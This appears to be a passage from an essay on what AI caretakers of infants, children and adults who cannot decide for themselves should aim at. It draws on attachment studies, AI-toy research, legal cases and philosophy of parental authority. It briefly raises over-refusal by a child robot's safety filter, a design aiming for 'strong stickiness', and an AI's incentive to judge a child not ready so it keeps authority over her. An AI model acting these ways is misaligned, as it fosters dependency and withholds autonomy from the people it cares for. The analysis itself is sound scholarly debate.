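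### Would a machine be more like the family or the institution?

The trial shows that a family is better for a baby than a crowded institution, but not which part of family life made the difference. Foster parents could give a child more talk, touch and individual attention, and many of them presumably came to love her. These came together, so the trial can't separate the effect of love from the effect of having someone who responds to her.

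The institutions also had human carers, but each looked after too many children. So the trial compared two kinds of human care, and an AI that answered every baby within seconds would be unlike either. The babies may have suffered because nobody responded to them, in which case a machine that always responds could prevent much of the harm. Or they may have suffered because they lacked an adult who was devoted to them, in which case the machine would not supply what was missing. The results fit both explanations, and an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve the trial needed to decide between them.

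Even the comparison between institutions and families may not apply fully elsewhere, according to the medical news site MDedge, because of particular features of Bucharest's institutions and foster care at the time.

### The robot nanny debate

In 2010, Noel and Amanda Sharkey warned in *The crying shame of robot nannies* that companies were developing childcare robots with the long-term aim of replacing carers. They asked whether a robot may restrain a child, who is responsible for its mistakes, and whether it deceives her by seeming to care. Their most pressing worry, based on research into attachment disorders, was that a child left largely to a robot might suffer lasting psychological harm.

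The journal *Interaction Studies* printed several replies. Joanna Bryson called hers *Why robot nannies probably won't do much psychological damage*. Tony Belpaeme and Anthony Morse thought it was too early to worry, since robots of the time were far from able to look after a child. The Sharkeys answered in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*.

Belpaeme and Morse's point was fair in 2010, but it is much weaker now when applied to conversation. Companies sold an estimated 22 million AI toys in 2025 (Spichak, 2026, *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*). The Sharkeys' central prediction remains untested, because it was about near-exclusive care rather than an hour with a talking toy.

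### What happens when young children meet AI toys

Researchers are only starting to study these toys. Spichak reports that the University of Cambridge team found just seven earlier studies, all published between 2019 and 2022, before toys with large language models became common.

*A super-duper awesome pet* describes play sessions at children's centres in London, where University of Cambridge researchers filmed 14 children aged three to five playing with Gabbo, a soft toy that talks through generative AI. Many were affectionate, and some hugged and kissed the toy. When one three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo misheard, called itself a happy little bot and suggested they keep having fun. Another offered it an imaginary present, and it replied that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. When a five-year-old said "I love you", Gabbo responded with a reminder to follow the guidelines.

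The researcher Emily Goodacre worries that children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of an adult, and get comfort from neither. She also points out that children who hug these toys may just have a vivid imagination, since children have always hugged toys that couldn't love them back.

In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) left a storytelling robot with ten children aged four to six for eight days. Parents first chose four words their child didn't know, and the robot used them in its stories. On average, the children recognised 2.6 more of the words afterwards. There was no comparison group, so they might have learned as much from a parent reading aloud. A parent or sibling was also there for most of the sessions.

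When the robot told a story about a pink axolotl, Sarah, who was four, begged it to wait while she fetched her own toy axolotl. She ran back to show the robot, but it went on explaining the word "gumption". Andrew, also four, said he didn't like the robot because "she doesn't want to talk to me". It had failed to understand him when he asked for another story.

Better speech recognition would have prevented some of these failures, so they are weak evidence that a machine could never respond well. But a child might become too fond of a robot that did admire the axolotl. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) reports that some children seemed to have become very close to a robot after only a week, and recommends preparing families for the day the robot leaves. Antony and colleagues gave each child a photograph and a small printed model of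 the robot when they took it away.

Older children were harder to win over. In UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), eight children aged six to eleven began by asking three AI toys their names and tickling their toes. When the toys kept giving poor answers, the children called them ugly and joked about throwing them in the ocean. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 children aged seven to nine designed AI versions of toys they already owned. Most gave the toy a kind personality and a supportive role. When it behaved unexpectedly, they usually corrected it and tried again, and few went back to change its settings.

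| Study | Children | Ages | Time with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Cambridge | 14 | 3–5 | play sessions at children's centres |
| Antony and colleagues | 10 | 4–6 | eight days at home, about 85 minutes per child in total |
| UW News | 8 | 6–11 | two sessions |
| Xiao and colleagues | 76 | 7–9 | a two-week workshop in five schools |

The youngest of these children were a year older than Mira, and the longest study lasted two weeks. None of the four studies measured whether a child's attachment to her parents had changed. A study that did would have to start with babies and continue for years.

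### Training a robot on attachment theory

If attachment depends on how a carer behaves, engineers can try to train an AI to behave that way. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DINOCOMPANION*, did this for a dinosaur-shaped robot. They recorded 128 pairs of carers and children aged two to ten. Annotators then gave possible responses a preference score from 1 to 7 and a risk score from 0 to 4. The training objective rewards

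Δ = r_p − λ₀(1 + u) · r_s

where r_p is the preference score, r_s is the risk score and λ₀ sets how much risk counts. The term *u* measures how unsure the model is, so risk counts for more in unfamiliar situations. A further penalty stops the model from drifting too far from the one it started as.

Suppose that, when Mira cries over her puzzle, showing her a video scores 6 for preference and 2 for risk, while helping her scores 5 and 0. Wang and colleagues started λ, the weight on risk, at 0.45. If the model's uncertainty *u* is 0, the video gets 6 − 0.9 = 5.1 and narrowly beats helping, which gets 5. If *u* is 0.5, the video gets 6 − 1.35 = 4.65 and helping wins. This caution is sensible, but it works only if the annotators saw a risk in the video.

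Wang and colleagues tested the model on ten skills, including recognising emotions, comforting a child and encouraging her to explore. It averaged 57.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 53.4% and GPT-4o at 50.6%, both now old models. Human experts scored 72.3% on a sample of the tasks.

The dinosaur scored below other models on some of the tasks that make up the average. On choosing a suitable response to a child's emotion, it scored 37.6% and Gemini scored 61.2%. On spotting signs of insecure attachment, it scored 69.7%, while the general-purpose model it was built from had scored 78.0% before the special training. The dinosaur's overall score may also be inflated, since its training data and its test both seem to come from the same 128 families.

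Even a perfect score would show only that the model can judge short clips as experts do. A secure attachment develops over months, and nobody has tested whether any child forms one with the robot or how doing so would affect her other relationships. The published design also aims for "strong stickiness", which is a strange aim for a secure base, since it has to let the child wander off.

The robot has a safety filter that replaces risky replies with a refusal. At the recommended setting, it refuses 9% of the time and lets 1.2% of high-risk replies through. That might be a reasonable tradeoff for an adult's chatbot, but if Mira is frightened, a refusal is itself a failure to respond to her.

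### Protecting the child's access to people

No experiment has shown that a machine can give a baby what a devoted adult gives her. If love is good in itself, a machine without feelings cannot give her that good. An AI caretaker should therefore treat Mira's time with people who love her as a separate good, set a minimum for it, and not count its own attention towards that minimum. For example, three cheerful hours with the AI would not make up for a day on which nobody hugged her.

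That is another reason to call in Mira's grandmother when Mira is stuck on her puzzle, even if the AI is the better teacher. But if her grandmother has been up all night, the AI should probably help Mira itself and let her grandmother sleep, because Mira will need her later.

*From "quantifying the child" to "supporting the caregiver"* (2026), a short review by paediatric researchers in China, goes further. It proposes that AI for families should plan meals, organise the calendar and look up reliable advice, so that parents have more time and patience for their children. In ordinary homes, it should not track or score the child at all. The review argues that constant comparison with other children makes parents anxious, that false alarms lead to unnecessary treatment, and that a parent who checks an app to find out whether her baby is hungry is looking at the app instead of the baby. Doctors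 could still use AI to screen for particular conditions.

AI could also help parents play with their children. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) mentions research in which AI gave parents ideas for games with their preschoolers. Mira's father might get a suggestion for a game about a bear who has lost his hat, then put the phone away and play the bear himself.

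The evidence for the proposal is indirect. The review cites a meta-analysis in which training for parents reduced their stress by 0.38 standard deviations, and another in which video feedback increased carers' sensitivity to their children by 0.34. Neither figure measures the effect of an AI that does the shopping. Parents might spend the hour it saves looking at their phones, so the review calls for randomised trials that check how parents use the time and whether children benefit. Video feedback also requires recording parent and child together, so a home AI that offered it would break the review's own rule against collecting data on the child.

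An AI with continuing responsibility for a toddler could not follow that rule strictly, since it has to notice if she is choking. It could still avoid ranking her vocabulary against other two-year-olds'. It should also be careful about scoring the adults. The dinosaur robot can flag a carer's discouraging remarks as a risk to attachment, but a grandmother who knows that a machine is assessing what she says may talk to Mira less.

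A more serious problem is that the proposal assumes there is a caregiver to support. Nelson and colleagues cite estimates of eight million children living in institutions worldwide, and many others live with parents who neglect them. Lithuania, which has been trying to close its institutions, still had 1,310 children in them in July 2023, according to *Helping Institutionalised Children through a Trusting Relationship*. An AI that organises a family's calendar can't help a baby who has no family. If she would otherwise lie awake in a silent ward, a machine that sings to her and tells a nurse that she has been crying for twenty minutes is probably better than nothing, and it would be cruel to withhold it because a mother would be better.

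But how good the alternative is depends partly on what other people decide. Bucharest had almost no foster care in 2001, and the researchers found 56 families by advertising for them. An institution with calm, well-entertained babies might never advertise for families. The trial had a rule that no child would stay in an institution just because of the study. A similar rule here could be that no child should wait longer for a family because an AI is keeping her company. The AI should keep reporting that she has no family to care for her, even when she seems content.

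## What if stable preferences never come, or have been lost?

Joseph Saikewicz lived in Massachusetts institutions from 1923 until he died in 1976, aged 67. He had a profound intellectual disability, and a judge put his mental age at about two years and eight months, not far from Mira's. He made his wishes known with gestures and grunts. When doctors asked whether he was in pain, he couldn't answer in a way they understood.

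Mental age is a crude measure for a man who had been an adult for almost fifty years, but Saikewicz's case is still a problem for any alignment target that relies on a child growing up. Mira's carers can hope that she will one day approve of how they treated her, and they can save choices for her to make at twenty, but nobody could do either for Saikewicz.

### What would he have chosen?

In April 1976 doctors found that Saikewicz had a form of leukaemia that always kills. Chemotherapy offered him a 30–40% chance of remission, which would probably last two to thirteen months. It would also make him much sicker at first, and staff might have to restrain him during treatment. Without it, he would probably die within weeks or months, in little pain. Most people who can choose for themselves take the treatment. The judge decided against chemotherapy, the state's highest court agreed, and Saikewicz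 died that September without pain.

The court explained its decision the following year in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (Liacos, 1977). It relied on substituted judgment, the rule of deciding as the patient would have if able. English judges developed the rule in the early nineteenth century to allow gifts from an incompetent person's estate that he would probably have made himself. The Massachusetts court asked what Saikewicz would choose if he were competent, taking into account that he was not and never would be.

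Liacos did not think the majority's choice of chemotherapy settled the matter. Patients who ask for it know why they feel ill, and hope makes the illness easier to bear, but Saikewicz would have known only that people were hurting him. A fair comparison would require asking people whether they would accept painful, unfamiliar treatment in a strange place for reasons they could not understand.

The court's question seems to have no answer. A Saikewicz who could weigh remission against nausea would have led a different life, perhaps with a job, a faith and grandchildren he wanted to see again. He might have taken the drugs or refused them, and nothing about the real Saikewicz shows which he would have chosen.

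New York's highest court took this view in *Matter of Storar* (1981). John Storar was 52, had a mental age of about 18 months, and was dying of cancer. He needed blood transfusions to keep him from bleeding to death, and his mother wanted them stopped. The court refused. It said that asking what he would want if he were competent was like asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer. It treated him like an infant, whose parents may not refuse life-saving treatment.

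The decision about Saikewicz is well supported even without the imaginary chooser. The treatment would have terrified him and gained him about a year at best, and anyone deciding in his best interests would count those facts too. But the court was right to consider what chemotherapy would be like for him rather than for the average patient. An AI caretaker can likewise consider what a blood test would be like for Mira without inventing a competent version of her.

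### Building an idea of the good from someone's responses

Only someone who knew Saikewicz could see a treatment from his position, and hardly anyone knew him. His two sisters, the only relatives the authorities could find, preferred not to be involved.

In *Justice through Trust* (2005), Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis discuss the complaint that social contract theories, which derive justice from an agreement, leave out people who can't bargain. In later work, they argue that someone with a severe intellectual disability can have her own idea of the good if a trustee helps her build it. They compare the trustee to a prosthetic limb, since a person with an artificial leg is still the one walking, even though the leg does part of the work.

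Suppose Daniel is forty and doesn't speak. His carer notices that he goes still when it rains. She plays him a recording of rain, which he ignores. She moves his chair to the window, where he stays for an hour, and then to the porch, where he laughs when the drops reach his hands. After some months she can say that Daniel likes weather on his skin and hates sudden voices. She bases both conclusions on his responses, and his later responses could show that she is wrong.

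It matters that she could be wrong, because trustees bring their own values. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study of people who make decisions for patients with dementia. The decision-makers' own values and assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment. A carer who loves gardens may likewise see a love of gardens in Daniel.

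An AI could point out that Daniel has left the garden early on nine of his last ten visits. It could also pass on what one carer has learned to the next. But it would be risky as his only trustee, because it also helps decide what he gets to respond to. If it never offers him the porch when it rains, its records will show no interest in rain, though he might enjoy it. Even with a very good account of Daniel, a doctor could know that a drip will frighten him but not whether he would accept the fear for another six months of life.

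Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has a severe intellectual disability and does not speak, puts more weight on relationships. Philosophers have often tied moral standing to the ability to reason. Kittay thinks this leaves out what matters about Sesha, who loves music and returns the affection of the people around her. Such relationships are good for Sesha, and they are how anyone learns what else is good for her. Liacos contrasts Saikewicz with Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state whose father could draw on years of closeness when he had to decide about her respirator.

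Kittay also disagrees with Nussbaum about whether one list of capabilities can fit everyone. Sesha will never plan her life or weigh candidates in an election. Nussbaum still keeps the same list and thresholds for her, largely for political reasons. If a government could set lower goals for people with disabilities, it would have an excuse not to pay for teaching that might take someone further than expected. Where a person can't exercise a capability herself, Nussbaum would let a guardian exercise it for her. Kittay objects that this measures Sesha against a norm she can't meet, so her life looks like a misfortune however much she enjoys it.

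An AI caretaker could side with Nussbaum when deciding what to offer and with Kittay when judging how things are going. Nussbaum's list gives it a reason to keep offering Daniel choices, since he may yet learn to choose his own breakfast. On Kittay's view, an afternoon on the porch may be the best part of his week even though it does little for his practical reason.

### When earlier values conflict with present pleasures

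Someone with dementia once had stable preferences, and they may conflict with what she wants now. In 1993, Ronald Dworkin gave the example of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student called "one of the happiest people I have known". Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* that Dworkin asks us to imagine Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing all but palliative care if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

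Dworkin separates two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in how life feels, such as enjoying a sandwich. Critical interests are interests in having the kind of life one judges to be good, such as being a devoted parent or staying independent. Margo can no longer think about her critical interests, but Dworkin holds that she still has them. He also thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character. Margo can't do that any more, so he gives authority to the directive she made when she still could. On his view, respect for her autonomy and concern for her good both favour withholding the antibiotics.

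The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser gives priority to the woman as she is now. She argues that many people take life as it comes and don't treat it as a story that needs the right ending. People who sign directives may know little about what dementia is like, and they can't revise the document if they turn out to enjoy their lives. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* also challenges Dworkin's claim about autonomy, arguing that respecting autonomy requires honouring only the desires a patient can be said to have now.

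Agnieszka Jaworska thinks this debate overlooks people who have lost some abilities but not others. A patient who can't plan or see her life as a whole may still value things. A patient who values something, rather than just wanting it, thinks it is worth caring about and that it would be a mistake to stop, and she may feel proud or ashamed of how she lives up to it. If a patient can still value things, Jaworska says, respecting her autonomy means helping her act on her present values while other people do the planning.

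Suppose Mira's grandmother, a vegetarian for fifty years, develops dementia and reaches for a ham sandwich. Dworkin's view gives the AI a reason to offer her something else, and Dresser's gives it a reason to let her enjoy the ham. On Jaworska's view, the AI should first find out what she still cares about. If she puts the sandwich down in dismay when someone tells her what is in it, she still values not eating animals and only needs help noticing when food contains meat. If she shrugs and takes another bite, she may no longer hold that value.

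In practice the AI can usually serve a meal she likes that has no meat. No such compromise is possible with Margo's pneumonia. Dresser seems to have the better case there, because if the directive were followed, Margo would lose everything she now enjoys for the sake of values she no longer holds. But doctors in many places must follow a valid directive, and an AI caretaker has no authority to overrule it.

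### Predicting what a patient would choose

When a patient has left no directive, her family usually has to guess. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates answered the same questions about imagined illnesses. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 68% of the time.

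In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed that a statistical tool might do better. Researchers would survey thousands of people about the treatments they would want, and the tool would predict a patient's choice from the answers of people like her. Critics objected that this treats her as a typical member of a group. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a personalised version, a language model trained further on the patient's own writings, statements and past decisions.

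*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) is the first proof of concept using machine learning. It used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used the kind of information found in medical records, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three predicted these wishes more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. Earp and colleagues point out that two of the models' developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier thought it too optimistic to expect a personalised predictor to overcome its technical problems soon.

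The result is promising, but a tool this accurate is still wrong about three people in ten. Accuracy also depends on how much people agree with one another. If 65% of a group wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered yes would be right 65% of the time.

*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested how much such a tool depends on a person's earlier choices. GPT-4, now an old model, predicted the answers of 50 synthetic patients modelled on real people with a history of cancer. Each question offered two treatments, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 was right 53% of the time when given five of a patient's earlier answers, and 64% when given ten.

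Saikewicz had no earlier answers of this kind, and a better model could not supply them. Nobody could check its prediction either, because a predictor's accuracy is the share of people whose stated choice it gets right, and Saikewicz never had a choice to state. A model could still use his age, sex and illness to make a prediction from other people's answers. It would probably recommend chemotherapy because most people choose it, but Liacos rejected that inference.

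Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, reach the same conclusion about children who will never be able to make their own medical decisions. No competent adult was once in their position, so there is nobody to ask. Predicting such a child's preferences also can't be justified as respect for her future autonomy, because she will never have any. Wilkinson and his colleagues would base decisions on the child's best interests and give some weight to what she wants now.

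*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes a broader objection to personalised predictors. If a patient's messages and posts reveal what she would want, her family and doctors can read them directly, and if they don't, the predictor can't help much. This seems less convincing when a patient leaves forty years of email, because an AI could at least find the relevant passages.

Predicting how Daniel will react can still help him. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using preference predictors to improve decisions about a patient's best interests. An AI that had known Daniel for years might predict that he would fight a drip but swallow a tablet in yoghurt. His carers would find out at the next dose whether the prediction was right.

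### Which parts of Mira's target carry over?

| Part of the target | Daniel, who never had settled preferences | Mira's grandmother, if she develops dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from severe pain and fear | yes | yes |
| Activities she enjoys, such as music or play | yes | yes, including new ones |
| Time with people who love her | yes | yes |
| Some control over what happens next | yes | yes |
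| Her approval as a competent adult | no | only what she said or valued earlier |
| Keeping major life choices open | no | mostly no |
| Boredom now for the sake of a skill later | only if he will get to use the skill | rarely |

The goods in the first four rows don't depend on growing up. Nobody can excuse a dull year for Daniel as preparation for adulthood. He can still learn, though, and a month of practice with a switch that starts his music may be worthwhile if he then uses it for years.

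Approval and an open future matter for Mira only because she is likely to grow up and choose for herself. Some children will die of illness before then, and Wilkinson and colleagues group them with children who will never be able to decide. An AI caring for a dying child should not spend her afternoons on skills she would need only as an adult.

It is harder to be sure that a two-year-old with a disability will never make her own choices. If her carers wrongly assume she won't, they may stop teaching her the things that would have let her choose. The AI should therefore keep preparing her to make her own choices until there is strong evidence that she won't be able to.

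## Who fills in the target, and when does the child's own word take over?

Someone has to decide when that evidence is strong enough, whether music belongs on the list of goods, how much play is enough, and how many dull afternoons a better reading score is worth. An engineer at the company that makes Mira's AI could settle all of this in a morning. Mira can't yet object, and her parents might never hear about it.

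### The best interests standard

Judges who decide for children usually apply the best interests standard, the legal rule that a decision for a dependent person should serve that person's overall good. Unlike substituted judgment, it doesn't require anyone to guess what a two-year-old would have chosen. Article 3 of the UN's 1989 *Convention on the Rights of the Child* makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration" whenever courts, lawmakers, public authorities or welfare institutions take actions that concern her. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' right and duty to guide her in a way that fits her "evolving capacities". Article 12 entitles her to express her views and requires adults to give those views due weight according to her age and maturity.

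Critics often complain that "best interests" is too vague to constrain anyone. Two judges can apply the standard sincerely and still send the same child to different homes, because one thinks children need discipline and the other thinks they need freedom. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the Convention, concedes much of this in *General comment No. 14* (2013), acknowledging that governments have used the idea to justify racist policies and that parents have used it to serve themselves in custody disputes.

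The Committee asks decision-makers to consider seven things: the child's views, her identity, her family ties, her care and safety, any special vulnerability, her health and her education. It does not try to say what is best for any particular child. The list is open-ended and unranked, and the weight of each item changes from case to case, so two judges could use it and still disagree.

The procedure constrains decision-makers more than the list does. No one may use a view of a child's interests to override her rights under the Convention. Whoever makes a formal decision must state the facts, the considerations that counted and how they were weighed against each other. If the decision goes against the child's wishes, the reasons must explain why, and someone else must be able to review the decision. A judge can still be prejudiced, but a prejudice is easier to challenge once it is in writing.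 The Committee also wants decisions to be quick and, where possible, revisable. Speed matters at Mira's age because a six-month appeal would last a quarter of her life so far.

It makes sense that parents and teachers don't have to go through all this for everyday decisions, such as whether to serve porridge or toast. An AI caretaker's decisions are mostly of this kind too, but the settings behind them apply to every child who has the product. Suppose the company has the AI offer a crying child a video after two minutes instead of five. The change is small in each home, but it could affect a million children. For policies on that scale, the Committee asks governments to predict the effects on children in advance and check them afterwards, and the same reasoning applies to the company.

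### Parents, the state and the company

Parents know their child, and she is usually attached to them. Brighouse and Swift argue that parents also have a claim of their own, because raising a child gives adults a kind of responsibility and a kind of love that no other relationship offers, and many people can't fully flourish without it. So on their view, an adequate parent may raise a child even if somebody else would do it slightly better. *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity* (Brighouse and Swift 2015) defends this "dual-interest" view against several critics.

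The state's claim is mainly to step in when parents fail. The Committee treats separating a child from her parents as a last resort and says poverty can't justify it. The state should help the family first. So a company couldn't argue that a baby should go to its machine because her family can't afford childcare.

The company has duties to the child but no claim to direct her upbringing. Its position is roughly that of a cot maker, which should refuse to sell a cot with dangerously wide gaps between the bars, whatever the parents want, but has no say over the child's bedtime. *Positive Alignment*, whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguishes guidance that users have authorised from goals that technologists impose on them, and argues that users and communities should choose the goals. Mira can't authorise anything, so someone has to do it for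 her, and a company that profits from her attention is a poor choice.

### Could the best available parent be a machine?

Gheaus rejects the claim that parents' own interests help to justify their authority. In *The best available parent*, she starts from the liberal principle that power over another person needs either that person's consent or a justification based only on the interests of that person and third parties. A baby can't consent, so Gheaus gives the right to raise her to whichever willing person would do the most for her.

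Gheaus compares parenting to rescue. If two people can save a drowning man and one would get him out sooner, the slower swimmer isn't entitled to do it just because the rescue would mean so much to the swimmer. She also imagines that storks bring babies, so that no newborn already has a relationship with anyone. She thinks we would then give each baby to the best available parent without worrying about disappointed adults.

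Gheaus's view would change less in practice than it seems to. It concerns who first gets the right to raise a child, and moving a child later is so hard on her that an adequate parent she loves will usually be the best one available. Gheaus adds in *The Best Available Parent* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that newborns generally already have a relationship with the woman who carried them, and that nobody can reliably predict which adult would suit a particular baby best.

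A critic might still object that an adult could lose the chance to be a parent for a tiny gain to the child. Gheaus suggests ignoring trivial benefits, such as slightly nicer lullabies, and counting only protection from harm. But she counts even small harms, including a child's grief over a dead cat, so an adult who longs to be a parent could still lose out to someone a little better at consoling children.

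Gheaus writes about people, but much of her argument could apply to a machine. It doesn't require a parent to be related to the child, or to gain anything from raising her. A machine could at least imitate several of the qualities she looks for, such as great patience and years of devotion without resentment. If we learned that babies without families did better with a machine than with any adult willing to take them, Gheaus's central principle would seem to favour the machine.

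One way to resist this is to argue that the real candidate is the company, because whoever can retrain the AI, raise its price or discontinue it has power over the child. The company's profits can't justify that power, and it can't credibly promise to be there in fifteen years, though a charity or a public body might be able to.

The other reply is that a machine can't supply what a parent must. Gheaus assumes that a child does better with a few committed adults who stay in her life than in even a well-run orphanage. She thinks that authority over a child brings a duty to have a close relationship with her, and she counts great pleasure in children among a good parent's resources. If love requires feelings and is good for a child in itself, a machine without feelings is at a serious disadvantage. This reply depends on what is good for the child, though, so better evidence could overturn it.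 Brighouse and Swift offer a firmer reply, based on the adult's interest in being a parent. A human who would be a good enough parent has a claim that a machine lacks, unless the machine has that interest too.

None of this threatens Mira's parents, because she already loves them. A more immediate question is whether they may switch the AI off. Gheaus separates authority over a child from association with her. Parents may have authority over their child without having the right to keep away adults whose company is good for her, such as a devoted grandmother. Gheaus gives adults this protection partly because they have their own interest in close relationships with children. No one has shown that a machine has such an interest, so a company would have trouble claiming the same protection for its AI. But if Mira has become attached to the AI, her parents have a reason to phase it out.

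### A strict upbringing and a liberal machine

Suppose Mira is six and her parents belong to a strict religious community. The company that made their AI trained it to encourage children to question what they hear. The parents give it five instructions.

| The parents' instruction | What the AI should do |
|---|---|
| Say prayers with her and read scripture every night | Follow it |
| Don't bring up other religions | Follow it while she is small |
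| If she asks, tell her that everyone believes what we do | Refuse, and suggest that she ask her parents |
| Teach her only enough reading for the prayer book | Refuse, and teach her to read properly |
| When she doubts, frighten her with hell | Refuse |

The first two instructions are ordinary religious upbringing. The Committee treats religion as part of a child's identity and sees value in continuity, but it doesn't accept culture as an excuse for denying a child her rights. The last two would harm the child whether or not the company values questioning. Terror is bad for a child on every theory of wellbeing considered so far, and a woman who can barely read has few ways to live outside the community or to contribute much within it.

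The third instruction is the hardest. The parents may say that an AI that won't confirm their faith is teaching Mira to doubt it, and they have a point, because a child will notice when a companion that answers everything else says "ask your parents." Still, the AI can decline to lie without arguing against their faith. It should not prompt her to question her religion, because her parents never asked for that and the company has no authority to decide it.

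Before parents buy the product, the company should tell them which instructions the AI will refuse, so that they can choose another product or none. This matters even more if a school or the state provides the AI. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that one of the laws California's governor signed in September 2026 lets families opt out of school laptops. Parents would have at least as strong a case for refusing an AI that talks to their child about God.

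If Mira stops believing at fourteen, the AI's instructions have to change. Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, argues that people acquire rights of conscience once they can hold convictions, because being made to violate their convictions can badly damage their self-respect at any age. Mira's parents can still ask her to come to family services, but the AI should stop leading her in prayers she doesn't mean.

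### What a baby's protest should count for

Mira can turn her head away from a spoon long before she has convictions. The Committee holds that babies have the same right as other children to have their interests assessed, with someone to represent them where necessary. It is less clear about how much a small child's views should count, because it ties their weight to age and maturity but denies that being very young reduces it. The most sensible reading is that nobody may dismiss a protest merely because it comes from a baby.

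Franklin-Hall explains why a baby's protest can't have the authority of an adult's refusal. An adult restrained for her own good may feel demeaned because the restraint overrides her attempt to direct her own life. A baby has no idea of herself as directing a life, so holding her still frustrates her without demeaning her. But frustration is bad for her, so the AI always needs a reason to override her.

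How good a reason the AI needs to overrule her depends on what she is protesting about. A healthy baby who turns away from the spoon probably knows better than anyone whether she is full, so the AI should stop. If she screams at a vaccination, the nurse should go ahead while someone she loves holds her, because she is protesting about the needle and can't know about measles. Most cases fall between these. If Mira fights having her hair washed, the AI might try a flannel, let her hold the cup or wait until tomorrow. A good working rule is to give way unless that would do her more harm than the distress of being overruled.

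Repeated protests deserve more attention than single ones. If Mira cries whenever a particular babysitter arrives, the AI should tell her parents, though she may only be crying because her mother is about to leave. If she cries whenever the AI speaks, the AI shouldn't be the one to decide why. It also shouldn't treat silence as agreement, because a child may stop protesting once she has learned that it achieves nothing.

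Deferring to the child also gives her practice in making decisions. Hugh LaFollette argues in *Circumscribed Autonomy* that treating even fairly young children as if they couldn't make any decisions makes it harder for them to become autonomous adults.

### When should the AI stop deciding?

The simplest rule is to let a child decide for herself from a fixed age. According to the legal scholar Clare Ryan, the age of majority is a bright line between dependence and autonomy, though the law now grants some liberties in stages before it. Digital Watch's *UNICEF warns of AI risks to child online safety* describes one such stage in Vietnam, where a decree requires the consent of a child aged seven or older, as well as that of her parents or caregivers, to disclose her personal information. A fixed age is easy to apply, but it ignores how much children of the same age differ.

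Testing her competence for each decision would take account of those differences. An eight-year-old might be competent to choose a hobby but not to refuse an operation. Even then, the law may let her consent to something before it lets her refuse it. Tucker, in *Developing Autonomy and Transitional Paternalism*, notes that in many places adolescents can consent to life-saving treatment but can't necessarily refuse it. The philosopher Neil Manson defends this as a result of the teenager and her parents sharing the power to consent. If either can authorise the treatment, her refusal alone won't stop it. Tucker replies that the power could be shared differently. For example, if both had to agree, either could block the treatment.

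Franklin-Hall thinks the competence test fails for teenagers. He cites the psychologist David Moshman, who found that reasoning varies enormously among people over twelve and that age explains surprisingly little of the variation. If a test of judgement were scored out of 100, nearly every adult and most fifteen-year-olds might pass with a mark of 40. If the pass mark were 70, most fifteen-year-olds would fail, but so would many of their parents. If competence is what gives people the right to run their own lives, we can't require 70 of teenagers and only 40 of adults.

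Yet parents and schools want to give teenagers much more than the minimum competence. Franklin-Hall argues that stage of life matters in its own right. Above all, we should respect a person's authority over her life as a whole, including her work, relationships and values. A fifteen-year-old's restrictions would interrupt the life a woman of forty had already built. The fifteen-year-old is still preparing for hers, everyone goes through the same period of restriction, and she knows when it will end. So a mother can reasonably be stricter with her sixteen-year-old than with her twenty-two-year-old, even if the younger one is more sensible.

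Franklin-Hall himself sets some of the argument's limits. The restrictions must benefit the teenager and leave her a good range of options as an adult. A teenager who is likely to die young should get an adult's freedom earlier, because she isn't at the beginning of her life. He also rejects treating adults with intellectual disabilities as children. Daniel, the man who likes rain on his hands, is forty and should direct his own life as far as he can with help. Franklin-Hall's claim that teenagers don't generally find such restrictions demeaning is the weakest part of the argument, because some plainly do.

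An AI would make competence tests more tempting, because it could assess Mira constantly at almost no cost. But it would then be deciding when its own authority ends, and if its makers rewarded it for keeping her safe, it would have a reason to judge that she wasn't quite ready. The AI can't change when she reaches a fixed age, so its authority over her should end at the age of majority at the latest, as long as she has the minimal competence that almost all adults have.

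Before then, authority should pass to her one matter at a time. The Committee describes a shift from direction to reminders and advice, and later to an exchange between equals. At two, Mira can choose which coat to wear, but she has to wear one. When she is eight, the AI can mention that it is raining. When she is fifteen, it can tell her the forecast if she asks.

### What current rules tell AI systems to do with minors

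The third version of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* (2025) sets ten requirements for governments and companies, including support for children's best interests, development and well-being, and adds material on AI companions. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* (2026) goes beyond preventing harm and calls for systems that adapt to a child's stage of development, help her learn how to think and encourage independence instead of emotional dependency. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (June 2026) compared regulation in six jurisdictions and found that few had rules specifically for chatbots.

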